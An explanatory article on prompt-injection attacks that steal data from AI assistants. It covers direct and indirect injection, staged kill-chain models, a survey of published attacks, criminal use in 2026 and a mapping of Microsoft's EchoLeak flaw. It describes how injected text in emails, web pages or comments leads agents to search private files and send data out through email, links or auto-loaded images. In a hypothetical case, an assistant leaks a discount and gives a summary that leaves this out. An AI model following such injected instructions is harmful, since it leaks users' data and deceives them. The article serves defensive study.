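# Prompt injection attacks that steal data, and the staged model used to place defences against them

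## What prompt injection is and how it makes a model reveal data

Prompt injection is text that a large language model (LLM) follows as an instruction, although the text's author has no authority to give one. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, and they work by continuing the text they are given. Many assistants now read their users' email, search company files and send messages. An attacker who gets an instruction into the text such an assistant reads may be able to make it reveal private data. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications.

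A thief who works this way usually has to get past several controls in turn. A control is any measure that blocks, limits or detects an attack. Security specialists therefore use a staged model, which divides the theft into a series of stages, each of which a defender can block. Before describing the stages, we need to explain how a stranger's instruction ends up next to private data at all.

### How the context window comes together

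The context window is all the text a model has available when it produces a reply. The software around the model assembles this text, much of which the user doesn't see in the chat box. It starts with the system prompt, in which the company running the assistant sets out the assistant's job and rules, and then adds the user's request. If the request calls for information, the software searches a store of documents or messages and adds the results, a step known as retrieval. Models that can also act through tools are called agents. An agent issues a tool call, which is a request for software outside the model to perform an action such as searching a folder or sending an email, and the software adds the result to the context window too.

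Some of this text comes from people neither the company nor the user has reason to trust. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a case in a banking app. A customer asks for an overview of recent transactions, and the assistant fetches the records and passes them to the model. Each record includes a payment description written by whoever sent the money. In their test, a transfer of €0.02 was enough to put text the sender chose into the customer's context window.

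The model has no reliable way to tell which parts of its input are instructions and which are only material to work on. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything ends up as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers can label the untrusted parts, but a label is just more text. They can also train a model to give more weight to the system prompt, which makes that behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes the same view. In its post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, writes that inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". Results also vary from run to run, so an injection that has failed before may still work later.

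In a hypothetical case, Dana manages sales at a garden furniture maker. Her AI assistant can read her mailbox, search the company's shared files and send email in her name. A stranger emails her a question about delivery times. The message also asks the assistant for the largest discount the company plans to offer next season. Dana does not open the message, but that afternoon she asks the assistant to go through the day's mail and answer the routine questions.

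The software retrieves the mail, including the stranger's message, and places it in the context window below the system prompt and Dana's request. The model treats the stranger's request as part of the job. It issues a tool call to search the shared files, which returns a price plan containing the figure, 18%. It then issues another tool call to send the stranger a polite reply with the figure in it. Dana reads in the summary that someone asked about delivery times and that the assistant has replied.

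The stranger had no access to the shared files, but Dana did, and the assistant acted with Dana's permissions. The assistant took only actions that the company had built it to perform, and nobody stole a password or installed malicious software.

### Direct and indirect injection

Dana's case is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instruction sits in content that the model reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a document. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the assistant's input box. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe the step from direct to indirect injection as a reversal in which the user goes from attacker to victim. They add that one poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it, without further work by the attacker.

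When the attacker is the user, the model's reply delivers the stolen data. In September 2022 a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's model GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and within days people had made it publish the instructions its makers had given it. Members of the public were entitled to a reply about remote work, but not to change the bot's task. The only control was the wording of the prompt, and their text overrode it. Developers of public assistants should therefore assume that a determined user can obtain anything in the context window, and should never put another customer's record there.

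When the user is the victim, the attacker cannot see the conversation. If Dana's assistant had only mentioned the discount in its summary, the figure would have gone to Dana, who was allowed to know it. The stranger also needed exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. This requires an outgoing channel, which is any route by which data can leave, including messages, links, images that load automatically and other network requests. In Dana's case, the channel was the email tool.

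People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse or its operator told it not to do. Google, in an April 2026 post on attacks found on the web, describes direct injection as a user who "jailbreaks" a chatbot. Brodt and colleagues separate the two and make them successive steps of a seven-stage "kill chain". Injection gets the attacker's instruction into the context window, and jailbreaking gets past the model's refusal to carry it out. An attack may need both, but they note that a model will often comply without a jailbreak if the injected text asks for something it would ordinarily do, such as searching files or answering mail. A company that relies on its model's training to refuse harmful requests therefore has little protection against injected requests that look like routine office work.

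### The comparison with SQL injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, asked to translate a piece of text, followed a command inside the text instead. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after a familiar weakness of websites. The AI security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it had already reported the flaw confidentially to OpenAI on 3 May 2022.

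SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless program builds its query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, and if the visitor typed SQL, the database runs it. This attack is called SQL injection. Willison saw that programmers were building GPT-3 prompts the same way, by joining strings. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database can never run the input as a command. Willison hoped model makers would offer something similar.

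That hope faded quickly after a reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model took instructions and input in separate fields, and that text in the input field could still take over the model. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered the parameterised solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models. That same year, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, and attention moved from users who tricked chatbots to outsiders who planted text for other people's assistants to find.

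The NCSC post of December 2025 goes further and warns that the comparison with SQL injection can be dangerous. David C had noticed that experienced web security staff tended to misunderstand prompt injection because they assumed it resembled SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by enforcing a separation between commands and data that databases already make. LLMs make no such separation, so detecting attacks, marking data as data and training a model to prefer genuine instructions are all attempts to add one. David C thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. This forecast could be wrong, since the technology is still developing, but companies that sell such systems make similar statements. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026)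 writes that this is not the sort of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

David C prefers a comparison with the confused deputy, security engineers' term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges gets to act on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable" one and draws a design rule from this: when a model can use tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. For Dana's company, that means asking what a stranger could do with her file search and her outbox. If the answer is intolerable, the post suggests, the task may be a poor use for an LLM.

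Brodt and colleagues have a different objection to the SQL comparison, which is that prompt injection can do more damage. SQL injection mostly harms the database it reaches, while the harm from prompt injection extends to everything the application has permission to touch and is less predictable. The comparison does hold for the history of the two attacks. By David C's account, SQL injection has been around for nearly thirty years and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without guarding against it. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. The NCSC fears that companies are now building LLMs into most of their applications in the same way, this time with no equivalent of the parameterised query to protect them.

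### Three conditions for theft

If nobody can make the model immune, the defender has to look at what surrounds it. Willison's 2025 essay reduces the matter to a combination of three capabilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally, in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

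Dana's assistant met all three conditions. An outsider needs all of them at once to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. If the assistant loses access to the shared files and Dana's older mail, the stranger's text may still take over the model, but the model has no price plan to find. If it keeps that access but reads only what Dana and her colleagues write, the stranger cannot give it instructions. If it can read everything but send nothing, the model may look up the discount and write it into Dana's summary, but the stranger will never see it there. None of these changes requires a model that can recognise an attack.

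However, the condition has to be completely absent, not just less common. A filter that catches most malicious emails still leaves the assistant exposed to untrusted content, since the attacker can rephrase and try again. External communication is the easiest of the three conditions to underestimate. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. A single product can also meet all three conditions. His example is a connector for AI agents offered by GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector let an agent read public bug reports, which anyone can file, as well as private code stores, and publish proposed changes that others could read. A mailbox comes close to meeting all three, because it holds both private messages and messages from strangers and can usually send mail.

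The argument covers only data theft by someone outside the conversation. It does not apply when a user injects the prompt directly, because the model's reply then delivers the data to them. It also does not cover attacks that do harm without sending data out. In a test at the bank Bunq, described by Vissers and Van hamme, injection produced a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attacker wanted to deceive the customer, which did not require any data to leave.

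Vendors' fixes support Willison's emphasis on blocking the channels through which data leaves. His essay lists fourteen demonstrations of data theft between April 2023 and February 2025, against products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and the Claude app. It adds three from the weeks before he wrote, including EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. The models could presumably still follow injected instructions afterwards, but they could no longer send out the data they found. This works when one vendor controls the whole product. Users who combine tools from several makers can create the three conditions themselves, and then no single vendor can remove one.

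### Criminal use in 2026

Nearly everything on Willison's list came from researchers who wanted the flaw fixed. There is less evidence of what criminals do, though there was much more in 2026 than before.

Attackers have put injections on live websites. In March, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* described some that the security company Palo Alto Networks had detected. Some were meant to obtain sensitive information, and others to trigger payments or destroy data. One scam page contained hidden text meant to get its advertisement past an automated reviewer, although Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewer in real use. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text that pushed AI agents towards cryptocurrency payments.

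For its April post, Google searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for known injection patterns, then had a model classify the matches and people check the results. Most of the injections they kept were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI agents away. Only a few were meant to steal data, and these were crude; the example Google shows is a website author's experiment. Detections of malicious injections, both destructive ones and those meant to steal data, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for known patterns misses new ones, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount. Unit 42 concluded from its own data that criminals are actively using the technique in attacks. Both accounts could be right if many people are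 trying it but few are skilled at it yet.

Email is the more worrying route for an office assistant, because anyone can send a message. In October the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that carried an ordinary lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant summarising the inbox. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that these instructions could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. The injection was meant to lead the victim to the lure, and the theft would then follow by conventional means. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

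Criminals can also buy tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July, found such tools on closed criminal forums at prices from about $150 a month. Some of the samples were designed to make an assistant send out files or financial data. Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls the tools experimental and doubts that one of the PDF samples would work. It suggests that uptake has been slow because deceiving people still pays well enough.

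Counts of detected prompt injections can be misleading because they may include other kinds of attack. Microsoft (2026) built a search for emails containing a type of invisible character that researchers had used to hide instructions from human readers. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The increase came from ordinary phishing about business loans. The senders had used the characters to break up words that spam filters look for, and the messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to an AI.

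People other than criminals also inject prompts. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the cloud provider sent AI agents prompts that sought data from the machines they ran on, as a measure against abuse of its service. The company announced in December that it would stop.

Researchers were still well ahead of criminals. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) described a flaw, since patched, that let chat data leave ChatGPT despite a mode that restricted such transfers. Such demonstrations show that data theft is possible against a real product. Malicious attackers are also trying it, according to the reports from Google,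 Proofpoint and Barracuda, but none of these reports identifies a victim whose data an attacker obtained this way.

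## The stages an attack must pass through

The theft of Dana's discount would have failed if the assistant had ignored the email, the file search had returned nothing, or any other step had gone wrong. A staged model describes such steps in general terms so that a defender can check which ones have a control.

Several such models exist for attacks on AI systems. Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages, and the chip company NVIDIA divides it into five. *ChainWatch* (2026) uses six for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reproduces a fourth model, by the security company Forcepoint. All four sources call the sequence a kill chain, a term that the defence company Lockheed Martin brought into computer security in 2011.

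### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

In US military doctrine, a kill chain is the series of steps for attacking a target: find it, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, engage, and assess the effects. The word "chain" fits because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In 2011, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by three Lockheed Martin employees, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, applied the idea to computer intruders. It focused on well-funded groups that spent years stealing military and commercial secrets, often from networks that already had antivirus software and regular patching.

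Their model has seven phases. The intruder researches the target (reconnaissance), builds a malicious file (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and makes its code run (exploitation). The code then gives the intruder lasting access (installation) and opens a connection for controlling it remotely (command and control). The intruder can steal data or do other harm (actions on objectives) only after these six phases. Hutchins and colleagues argue that one effective control is enough to stop the attack, because the intruder has to complete every phase. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* still presents the model as a list of what adversaries "must complete in order to achieve their objective".

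The paper offers a table with the phases down the side and types of defensive action, such as detecting, denying or disrupting, across the top. Defenders fill in the controls they have and look for gaps. The table also shows how close a failed attack came to succeeding. In the paper's example, an intruder makes three attempts in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery, examine the file and discover that it exploits a previously unknown weakness. In March the intruder exploits the same weakness but changes the delivery, which gets past the controls that worked in December. The attempt still fails because the defenders have since added a control at a later phase.

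According to the paper, intruders have to reuse tools to keep their costs down, and each reuse gives defenders something to recognise. This argument is weaker for prompt injection, since attackers can reword a text with almost no effort. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks injected text down into functional parts, points out that two injections can share a structure without sharing any wording. A filter that searches for known phrases would catch one and miss the other.

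### The seven stages of promptware

Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for any input meant to make an LLM application do something malicious with the permissions it already has. The first version of their attack model, from January 2026, had five stages. In February they added a reconnaissance stage and split command and control from persistence into its own stage.

**Initial access** is the stage at which the attacker's text enters the context window. Every prompt injection must pass through it. It depends on the model reading something the attacker can write to, which in Dana's case was her mailbox.

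**Privilege escalation** is jailbreaking. On an ordinary computer, privileges are an account's rights. Here they are what the model will do, since its makers have trained it not to use some of its abilities. A thief can skip this stage when the request looks like routine work, as the stranger's did. Otherwise, success depends on the model's training, and a given jailbreak tends to become less effective as vendors update their models. Brodt and colleagues also include techniques for getting around limits in the surrounding software, such as a cap on how many agents can run while untrusted text is present.

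**Reconnaissance** means getting the language model to reveal what it is connected to and what it can do, so that an attacker can find valuable data without knowing the company's systems in advance. It happens after entry, rather than before the attack as in Lockheed Martin's model, and relies on the victim's language model to reason about what it can see. An attacker who already knows the product can skip reconnaissance. The paper lists no defence aimed specifically at this stage.

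**Persistence** means the injected text survives beyond a single reply. An attacker who needs to steal data only once can do without it. With persistence, a single injection can leak data repeatedly, or take effect later, when there is something worth stealing. This requires the application to store text that the model will read again. If the injected text is in a mailbox or document store, it takes effect only when a search retrieves it, and newer material gradually pushes it down the results. If it gets into an assistant's long-term memory, the software adds it to every later conversation.

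**Command and control** lets the attacker change the instructions after the injection. The stored text directs the assistant to fetch new instructions from a place the attacker controls, so the attacker could ask for prices one week and customer names the next. This stage depends on persistence and on the assistant's ability to load content from the internet. Brodt and colleagues say in a plain-language account of their model that an attack does not strictly require it.

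**Lateral movement** is the spread of an attack to other users, devices or applications. A thief needs this stage only when the application that reads the injected text cannot also read the data. For example, an outsider's support request can pass through a company's ticketing system to a programmer's AI tool, which may be able to read passwords. How far an attack can spread depends on the application's connections and permissions.

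In the **actions on objective** stage, the attacker does the intended harm, which in data theft is exfiltration. An attack cannot skip this stage either. Brodt and colleagues say that the possible damage depends on what tools and permissions the application has and how much it does without asking a person.

Therefore, only initial access and actions on objective occur in every theft. In the 2011 model, by contrast, blocking any phase stops the attack. If Dana's company wiped the assistant's memory every night, the stranger would still have the discount by the end of the first afternoon. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* also treats the promptware stages as optional and adds that they need not run in order.

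Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that initial access will succeed and to stop the attack at a later stage. If the attacker needs no stages between initial access and exfiltration, the only later stage left is actions on objective. That stage is too broad for data theft, because it covers both the model reading private data and the data leaving the company. A defender would use permissions to limit what the model can read and controls on outgoing channels to limit what can leave.

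### NVIDIA's model and the steps theft requires

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack into five stages, which are recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. During recon, the attacker studies the system from outside by reading its documentation and testing how it responds. Defenders can already act at this stage by restricting who may use the system, removing technical details from error messages and watching for probing. ChainWatch also puts two stages before injection. In one the attacker probes the available tools, and in the other the attacker behaves normally for a while so that monitoring software classifies the activity as ordinary use.

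In the poison stage, the attacker places text where a model will later read it, and in the hijack stage, the model reads and follows that text. The persist stage covers storage for later use, and the impact stage covers effects outside the model. In a further loop, called "iterate/pivot", attackers use a hijacked agent to reach more data or feed it new instructions.

NVIDIA gives the example of an attacker stealing data from an assistant that answers questions using a store of documents. Most of the documents are internal, but the store also collects comments from a public forum. The attacker discovers this and posts a comment containing a hidden instruction. When a user asks about the comment's topic, the software retrieves the comment along with internal documents. The model follows the instruction and puts the documents' contents into its reply, in a form that makes the user's browser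 send them to the attacker.

NVIDIA suggests controls at each stage after recon. The targeted company could clean public comments before storing them. It could have the model process public and internal text in separate calls, so that a hijacked call would have nothing private to send. Logs of the sources behind each answer would help staff find and delete the comment, which stays active as long as it is stored. The software could remove web addresses from replies, and the browser could refuse to contact unapproved sites, which would stop this theft even if the model had followed the instruction.

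The three models correspond roughly as follows.

| Event | Lockheed Martin, 2011 | Brodt and colleagues | NVIDIA | Needed for every theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker studies the target from outside | Reconnaissance | No stage | Recon | No |
| Attacker's material gets in | Weaponization, delivery | Initial access | Poison | Yes |
| System acts on it | Exploitation | Privilege escalation, if the model would refuse | Hijack | Yes |
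| Attacker explores from inside | No separate phase | Reconnaissance | No separate stage | No |
| Attack survives for later | Installation | Persistence | Persist | No |
| Attacker sends new orders | Command and control | Command and control | Iterate/pivot | No |
| Attack spreads | Actions on objectives | Lateral movement | Iterate/pivot | Only if the data is elsewhere |
| Data leaves | Actions on objectives | Actions on objective | Impact | Yes |

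A model of data theft alone can leave out the optional stages and divide the rest more finely. It has five steps:

1. The attacker's text enters the context window.
2. The text escapes detection.
3. The model obeys it.
4. The model reaches private data.
5. The data leaves.

Escaping detection is a step only if the company has a filter or monitor that could catch the text. A thief must complete all the other steps, so by Lockheed Martin's rule, a control that reliably blocks any one of them prevents the theft. Willison's three conditions correspond to steps 1, 4 and 5.

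*Silent Egress* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for agents that open web addresses automatically. An address enters the session, the software fetches the page and adds its text to the context window, the text changes the model's behaviour, the model issues a tool call, and the call sends private data to the attacker. Listing the automatic fetch separately shows another place for a control. A company could turn off automatic fetching so that the page never reaches the model by that route.

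### The survey of 36 attacks

Brodt and colleagues applied their seven stages to 36 published cases from 2023 to January 2026, most of them demonstrations by security researchers. They recorded which stages each case included and how the attacker achieved them, then counted the stages.

Two attacks with the same number of stages can differ in which stages they include. In one, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to start a video call that streamed the victim. The coders found five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and an action on objective. In the other, a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it fetch new instructions and send out user data. That attack also had five stages, but with command and control in place of lateral movement.

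| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

No case had more than five stages. The paper's abstract gives the number of cases with four or more stages as "at least twenty-one", while the table gives 22. The introduction gives 15, which matches the table's figure for 2025–2026 alone.

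Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages to four or more. The table is consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. There are only three cases from 2023, and the rise from 7 of 12 cases in 2024 to 15 of 21 in 2025–2026 could be due to chance. Lateral movement appeared in none of the cases from 2023, three from 2024 and eight from 2025–2026. The paper describes persistence and lateral movement as "standard components" of these attacks. That is reasonable for persistence, which appeared in 12 of the 21 latest cases, but not for lateral movement, which most of them lacked. Only two of the 36 cases had command and control of the kind the model describes. In several others, the attacker used the injection to run ordinary malware, which then handled remote control.

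The counts also depend on how broadly the coders applied each definition. Five of the 13 four-stage cases reach four only because the injected text stayed in a mailbox or document, where a later search could find it again. In Dana's case, one analyst might count two stages, initial access and exfiltration. Another might count four by adding persistence, because the stranger's email is still in the mailbox, and lateral movement, because the assistant went from the mailbox to the shared files.

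The security company Kodem raised this problem in *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review of the five-stage version. It asked whether two analysts would classify the same incident in the same way, and which stages are hard to tell apart in practice. It also objected that some of the cases relied on blog posts or press reports, and wanted each case graded by the quality of its evidence. Whether an attack counts as complete also depends on the list of stages. In January, Brodt and colleagues cited the calendar attack as a demonstration of the complete chain, but after the February revision the same attack covered only five of the seven stages.

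Published demonstrations cannot show how common attacks are, however carefully researchers classify them. Researchers choose products they expect to break and usually publish only their successes. Long chains also make better conference talks than short ones. A rise in the number of stages could mean that attackers have become more capable, that assistants have gained more tools to abuse, or that researchers have become more ambitious. Brodt and colleagues report that targets have changed from plain chatbots to assistants built into operating systems and programming tools, so this shift explains at least some of the increase.

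Measurements of the web start from a defined set of pages, so researchers can estimate how often injections occur there. One such study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), found them on thousands of pages, most of them generated from a fairly small set of templates. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) puts that study's result at over 12,000 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. Such counts need careful checking. In Google's early searches for its April study, many matches came from research papers and educational posts about prompt injection.

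Google's researchers also concluded that, as of April, attackers had not yet made large-scale use of published work on data theft, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. However, a web scan covers only the start of an attack, because it finds text planted on web pages but cannot show whether a model obeyed it or whether any data left the system. A company therefore cannot use the survey or the scans to estimate how likely its own assistant is to leak data.

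### Objections to the malware analogy

Brodt and colleagues describe promptware as a new class of malware. Kodem accepts the central idea that injection is only the start of an attack, but finds the comparison with malware imprecise. Unlike most malware, promptware involves no executable program. Its persistence often depends on chance, because a search may not retrieve the injected text. Its spread depends on how a company's applications pass content to one another, and the damage depends on the application's permissions. Kodem prefers to call these attacks exploits of agent applications.

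The paper accepts some of this. Its definition of promptware refers to the application's permissions, and the paper distinguishes text that a search may retrieve from text that the software always loads. It also describes an email attack that copied itself into outgoing messages, so promptware can replicate much as a computer worm does. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "malware", which may lead defenders to look for a malicious file to scan or an infected machine to isolate, when the injected text could be one sentence in an ordinary email.

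Kodem's objection to the privilege escalation stage matters more in practice. Kodem argues that the paper treats the model's willingness as the boundary an attacker must cross, which could lead companies to focus on training models to refuse. Kodem places the real boundary in the software around the model, which controls what each tool may do and which actions need a person's approval. Dana's case supports this view, since her assistant never had anything to refuse. Brodt and colleagues would probably agree about the remedy, since they also recommend restricting what an agent may do. Kodem has a commercial interest in this emphasis because it sells software that protects applications while they run. However, the NCSC reached a similar conclusion when it advised designers to plan for whatever an attacker could do with the model's tools.

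The review also criticised the first version for leaving out the attacker's preparation, where many preventive controls belong. The February revision added reconnaissance, but only after entry. NVIDIA's model and ChainWatch are more useful for planning against outside probing. ChainWatch also partly answers another of Kodem's questions, about what a monitoring system would detect at each stage. For example, it lists a change from reading data to writing it as a sign of escalation, and a read followed by a network request as a sign of exfiltration.

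Brodt and colleagues give a more general reply in the paper itself, which is that attackers may skip, combine or reorder stages. They offer the model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". This is a fair defence of the model as a planning aid, but a weaker defence of the survey, because a count of stages means little unless the boundaries between them are clear.

### Classifying attacks by how the text is built

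*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions rather than by stage. These include whether the text came from a source the user trusted and whether a person inspecting it would notice the instruction. In one of its six public cases, the injection arrived in a "skill", an add-on the user had trusted, and ordinary inspection would not have revealed it. In the promptware chain, this would count simply as initial access, but a defender also needs to know that a rule admitting content from trusted sources would have let it through.

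Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier classifications, including the promptware chain, and found that most were organised by something other than how the injected text is built, or mixed several principles. Their own scheme, PIAtlas, published in October 2026, classifies attacks only by how the text is built, not by how it arrives, what the attacker wants or which stage the attack has reached. It lists six things an attacker can change to make the model comply with a given request: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspector can read it, the reason it gives for complying, the situation it describes, and the form of reply it demands. One attack can change several of these.

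This helps in judging whether a filter was tested broadly enough. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from 13 public benchmarks. They also labelled a sample of 4,000 from a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Contestants faked the source of their text in 76% of the templates, compared with 35% in the benchmarks, and disguised the text in 69%, compared with 5%. The agent benchmarks that developers often use to evaluate defences covered only two to four of the six types of construction. A filter that scores well on one of these may therefore have had little testing against the methods adaptive attackers prefer.

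The labels seem reliable because they closely matched those one of the researchers assigned independently to 300 templates. However, the comparison relies on a single contest, and the percentages describe public datasets, not attacks on real companies. Damianakis and Psounis also examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents. None needed more than three types of construction, and in many the decisive trick was how the text reached the model or how software displayed it. PIAtlas deliberately excludes both, so defenders still need a staged model to find where the data could have been stopped.

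## Mapping how data could leave a system: the EchoLeak case

A staged model lists the kinds of steps a theft requires. To apply it to a product, a defender has to find where those steps could happen, including which mailbox a stranger can write to, which files the assistant can open, and which part of the software could contact an outside server. The map also has to include the assumptions behind each control. In the case of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, Copilot had several controls along the route the data took, and each relied on an assumption that turned out to be false.

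### The mapping procedure

The method builds on what security engineers call source-sink analysis. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. With private data added, these are Willison's three conditions for theft, and the procedure starts with a list for each. It has six steps:

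1. List every place where an outsider's text can enter the context window, including email, shared documents, web pages and the results of tool calls.
2. List everything the assistant can read, and with whose permissions. If it uses the permissions of the person it is helping, it can reach more for a finance director than for a trainee.
3. List every outgoing channel, including those that work without anyone's action, such as images that a browser loads by itself.
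4. Join the lists into paths. Each path runs from an entry point, through some private data, to a way out.
5. Mark the crossings on each path, meaning the points where text or data passes between parts of the system that trust different people. Beside each crossing, write the control there and the assumption it rests on.
6. Mark the controls that share an assumption, because they can all fail at once.

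The third list is the hardest to complete, because data can also leave through what Microsoft (2025) calls covert channels. For example, an outsider who can observe whether the assistant used a certain tool may be able to learn the answer to a yes-or-no question from that alone.

The map has to show the system as it runs, which may differ from the design documents. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that trust assumptions "quietly accumulate" while software assembles the context window, and that AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components. One team may connect the mailbox because it believes another team's filter has made the mail safe, while the filter team believes that no private data will share the context window with the mail. Each belief is reasonable on its own, but writing both down reveals the conflict. Microsoft therefore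 advises developers to record data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design.

A large system will have more paths than anyone can deal with at once. Microsoft recommends ranking them by the damage they could do and using likelihood only to decide how to respond. Multiplying damage by likelihood can make a severe risk look negligible, even though an event that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide.

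### How EchoLeak worked and how Microsoft fixed it

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. To answer an employee's question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot operated before finding the EchoLeak flaw.

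*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is an account of the vulnerability by the team that discovered it. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the software retrieves the email along with internal material. The model follows the instructions and puts private information into its reply in a form that makes the employee's browser send it out while trying to load an image.

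"Zero-click" means that the employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still requires the employee to make a request that leads Copilot to retrieve the email, but the request need not be about the email's apparent subject. In Aim's demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, so defenders should not assume that a stranger's email will be too irrelevant to retrieve.

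Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May, and that five months was a very long time for such a repair. He said it took so long partly because the flaw was new, so Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain it to them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study drawn from public information, dates the final fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

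Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Customers would have had difficulty checking for themselves because, as Reddy and Gujral point out, an employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

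### The map of Copilot

Outsiders could get text into Copilot by emailing an employee or sharing a document. Copilot could then read whatever that employee could read. Its context window might also contain earlier conversations and details such as the names of the employee and the company.

Copilot could not send email on its own, but data could still leave through its replies, which appeared in a window that could display links and load images. These channels belonged to the software that displayed the replies, so a defender who looked only at Copilot's own tools would have missed them.

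Joining the lists gives the path Aim used, which has five crossings. The table shows the control at each crossing in January 2025 and what had to be true for it to work.

| Crossing | Control | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email enters the context window | Injection classifier | Injected instructions look different from ordinary mail |
| Internal files enter the same context window | The employee's access rights | Anything the employee may read is safe to combine |
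| The reply reaches the chat window | Link removal | The filter recognises every link and image the window can display |
| The browser requests an image | List of permitted sites | A permitted site will not pass the data on |
| A permitted site contacts an outside server | None that stopped the attack | Not applicable |

The last crossing is easy to leave out, because by then the request has reached one of Microsoft's own services and appears to have stayed inside the company.

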